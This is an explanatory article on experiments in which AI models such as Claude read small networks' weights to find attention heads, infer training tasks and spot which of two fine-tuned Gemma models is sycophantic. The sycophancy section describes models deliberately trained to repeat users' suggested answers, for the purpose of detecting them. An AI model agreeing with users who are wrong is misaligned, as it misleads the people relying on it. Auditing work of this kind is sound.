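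The last two steps look for K-composition, a term Claude used in every run. The relevant product is $W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g$, for a later head $h$ and an earlier head $g$. Without the embeddings, this product can't show which characters match. But its eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, so they can still show whether the later head tends to look for the directions the earlier head copied.

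Claude's list included the measured induction head in all 15 runs. For the romaji model, it named only that head every time. For the Python model, it always named four of the six heads in the last layer, and four random picks from that layer would include the measured induction head two-thirds of the time. The order of the scores is better evidence, because in every run each head on Claude's list had a higher measured score than each head it left out. Four random picks from the last layer would do this only one time in 15. However, the five runs on each model often gave identical answers, so they are not five independent successes.

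Claude did less well on previous-token heads. It found the right one in nine of ten runs on the romaji and English models, but always missed the Python model's strongest one, which was in the third layer. Claude had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer. That was true of the two-layer model in which Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism, but GPT-2 small has previous-token heads in later layers.

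These results show that a language model can apply a known analysis to a network it has never seen. Claude may have learned the method from published work, but it couldn't have memorised which heads to name. This makes the test fairer than asking an AI system to explain GPT-2's name circuit, which GPT-5 can describe from memory. The results don't show whether Claude could recognise a mechanism that nobody has described before. Each run cost about $1.40.

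### Why every model was "English"

Claude failed to identify the training language. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, with a stated confidence of 0.3 to 0.4, so its five correct answers on the English model are not evidence that it could identify the language. The experiment was only a partial replication under Kundu's rules.

The weights did contain a useful clue in the number of directions each model used to represent characters, because source code regularly uses many more different symbols than ordinary prose. Claude estimated about 75 to 100 directions for the Python model but only 26 to 38 for the other two. It noticed the difference but argued that the count was "too gradual for source code", and it never considered romanised Japanese.

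Astra may have answered correctly partly because its question was easier. Maier reports that Astra gave confidences between 0.48 and 0.62 "among three candidates", while Kundu gave Claude no candidates. If Astra's prompt listed the languages, Astra had a reason to consider romaji. The two studies also used different AI models and separately trained networks, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

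### Separating reading from guessing

Kundu tested for guesses more directly on the game-playing and image-generating networks by including ten untrained networks among the controls. If Claude named a task for one of these, it would be guessing. Claude recognised all ten as untrained, often because their weights still had the exact range that standard software uses at the start of training.

In another control, Kundu reordered the hidden units of trained networks. This leaves the function unchanged, so a sound reading should stay the same. For four networks trained on Atari games, Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts on the originals and 6 of 8 on the reordered copies. But Kundu decided this control was nearly trivial, because Claude reads the weights by row and column, and reordering the hidden units leaves the same set of values in each input row and output column.

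Claude's answers about the Atari networks drew on both the weights and what it remembered about the games. Each network received 128 bytes of the console's memory as input. Claude correctly identified which bytes had unusually large weights, then often recognised the game by recalling published lists of what those bytes mean. It never identified Ms. Pac-Man, for which it remembered no list that fitted.

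An experiment with four simple control tasks separated the two sources more clearly. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs so that all the networks had the same size. In the first version, that size accidentally matched the networks for LunarLander, a standard benchmark in which a program lands a spacecraft. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. A second version accidentally matched another benchmark, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts.

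In seven attempts on the second version, Claude mentioned that some inputs might be unused, and it answered all seven correctly. It got the other 21 wrong. In one successful attempt, Claude reasoned that an unused input receives no training signal, so its weights should still follow the pattern they had before training. It counted six inputs whose weights had changed and concluded that the task was Acrobot, in which a jointed pendulum must be swung up. The weights therefore contained the information Claude needed, but it usually settled on the familiar answer before looking for it.

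*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found a similar pattern when Claude Opus 5.5 read small image classifiers without tools. A network with 32-by-32-pixel inputs and ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Claude correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it also named CIFAR-10 for networks trained on pictures of fast food. It described an accurate classifier of satellite images as one for animal photographs, and interpreted an output as "frog" when the feature behind it responded most strongly to trees.

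Asking the same question without the weights is one way to detect such guesses. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) does this with small language models that must choose which of six shapes a network represents. If a model still prefers the same answer when only the weights are removed, the preference comes from the wording or the order of the options. Another version of the prompt replaces the weights with the name of the shape, to check that the model understands the instructions and can pick the right letter. If a model fails this check, its wrong answers when given the weights are hard to interpret, though passing doesn't show that it can read weights.

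Kundu's transformer experiment had no untrained or reordered controls. However, the correct head differed in each model and Claude's choices changed accordingly, so a fixed guess could not explain its correct head answers for romaji, English and Python. A fixed guess could explain its language answers, which never changed.

### Picking out a sycophantic model

A sycophantic model agrees with its user even when the user is wrong. Detecting sycophancy from the weights would be useful because a model's behaviour on test questions may not show everything it has learned. In both studies, the task was to identify which of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, was sycophantic.

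Kundu trained three pairs of models on questions in which the user suggested an answer but admitted to being unsure about it. One model in each pair learned to give the correct answer, and the other learned to repeat the suggestion. In tests, the sycophantic models always agreed with the user, while the others agreed with wrong suggestions 16–23% of the time.

| | Astra | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from the weights alone | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
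| Correct with attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs | 3 of 3 pairs, in 6 attempts |
| Embedding and vocabulary | unclear whether Astra had them | provided |

The last row may explain much of the difference. With the embedding, which Gemma also uses as its unembedding, Claude could calculate OV tables for individual heads. Many of the questions were multiple choice, with answers labelled A to D or 1 to 4. Claude compared how strongly each head copied these labels with how strongly it copied random tokens. In one model of each pair, heads in the later layers copied labels much more strongly, and Claude inferred that this model had learned to repeat the user's answer.

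Claude pointed out that an honest model must also output a label, and gave a confidence of only 0.70 to 0.75. The honest models did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, so the comparison was mainly between a model that copies the user and one that doesn't.

Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so Kundu counts its six correct answers as three successes. Random guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

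Kundu then checked the heads Claude had named by measuring their attention to the user's suggestion on 200 new prompts. To pass, a head's attention had to be at least twice as high in the sycophantic model as in the honest one, and higher by at least 0.10. None of the heads Claude had found from the weights passed. They gave about 0.08 of their attention to the suggestion in the sycophantic models and 0.01 to 0.03 in the honest ones. But Claude had claimed that these heads copy labels, not that they attend strongly to the suggestion, and Kundu did not ablate the heads to test this. Claude picked the right model each time, but its explanation remains unconfirmed.

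When Claude could also see attention patterns on prompts it wrote itself, it named different heads in earlier layers. All of these passed, and each ranked first or second among the model's 72 heads for the difference in attention to the suggestion. Claude therefore located the behaviour better with attention patterns than from the weights alone, even though it used the tool only two to four times per run.

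### Changing weights and learning to read them

Both studies also asked the AI models to write new networks and repair existing ones. In the best-known case, Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small language model that kept repeating itself, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit amounts to a known technique of pushing activations along a fixed direction.

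A different approach is to train a language model specifically to read weights. In *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), a model with 3 billion parameters receives a small transformer's weight matrices as a series of vectors, rather than as printed numbers, along with a question in ordinary language. The model sees a different small transformer at every training step, so it can't succeed by memorising particular networks. Its first task was to predict a small transformer's output for a given input.

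It reached 99.0% accuracy on unseen trained transformers after the researchers broke the calculation into steps. They concluded that the main difficulty was combining the steps, not getting information out of the weights. Anyone can check the task's exact answer by running the small transformer, but checking a description of how a network works requires the kinds of test that Kundu applied to the named heads.
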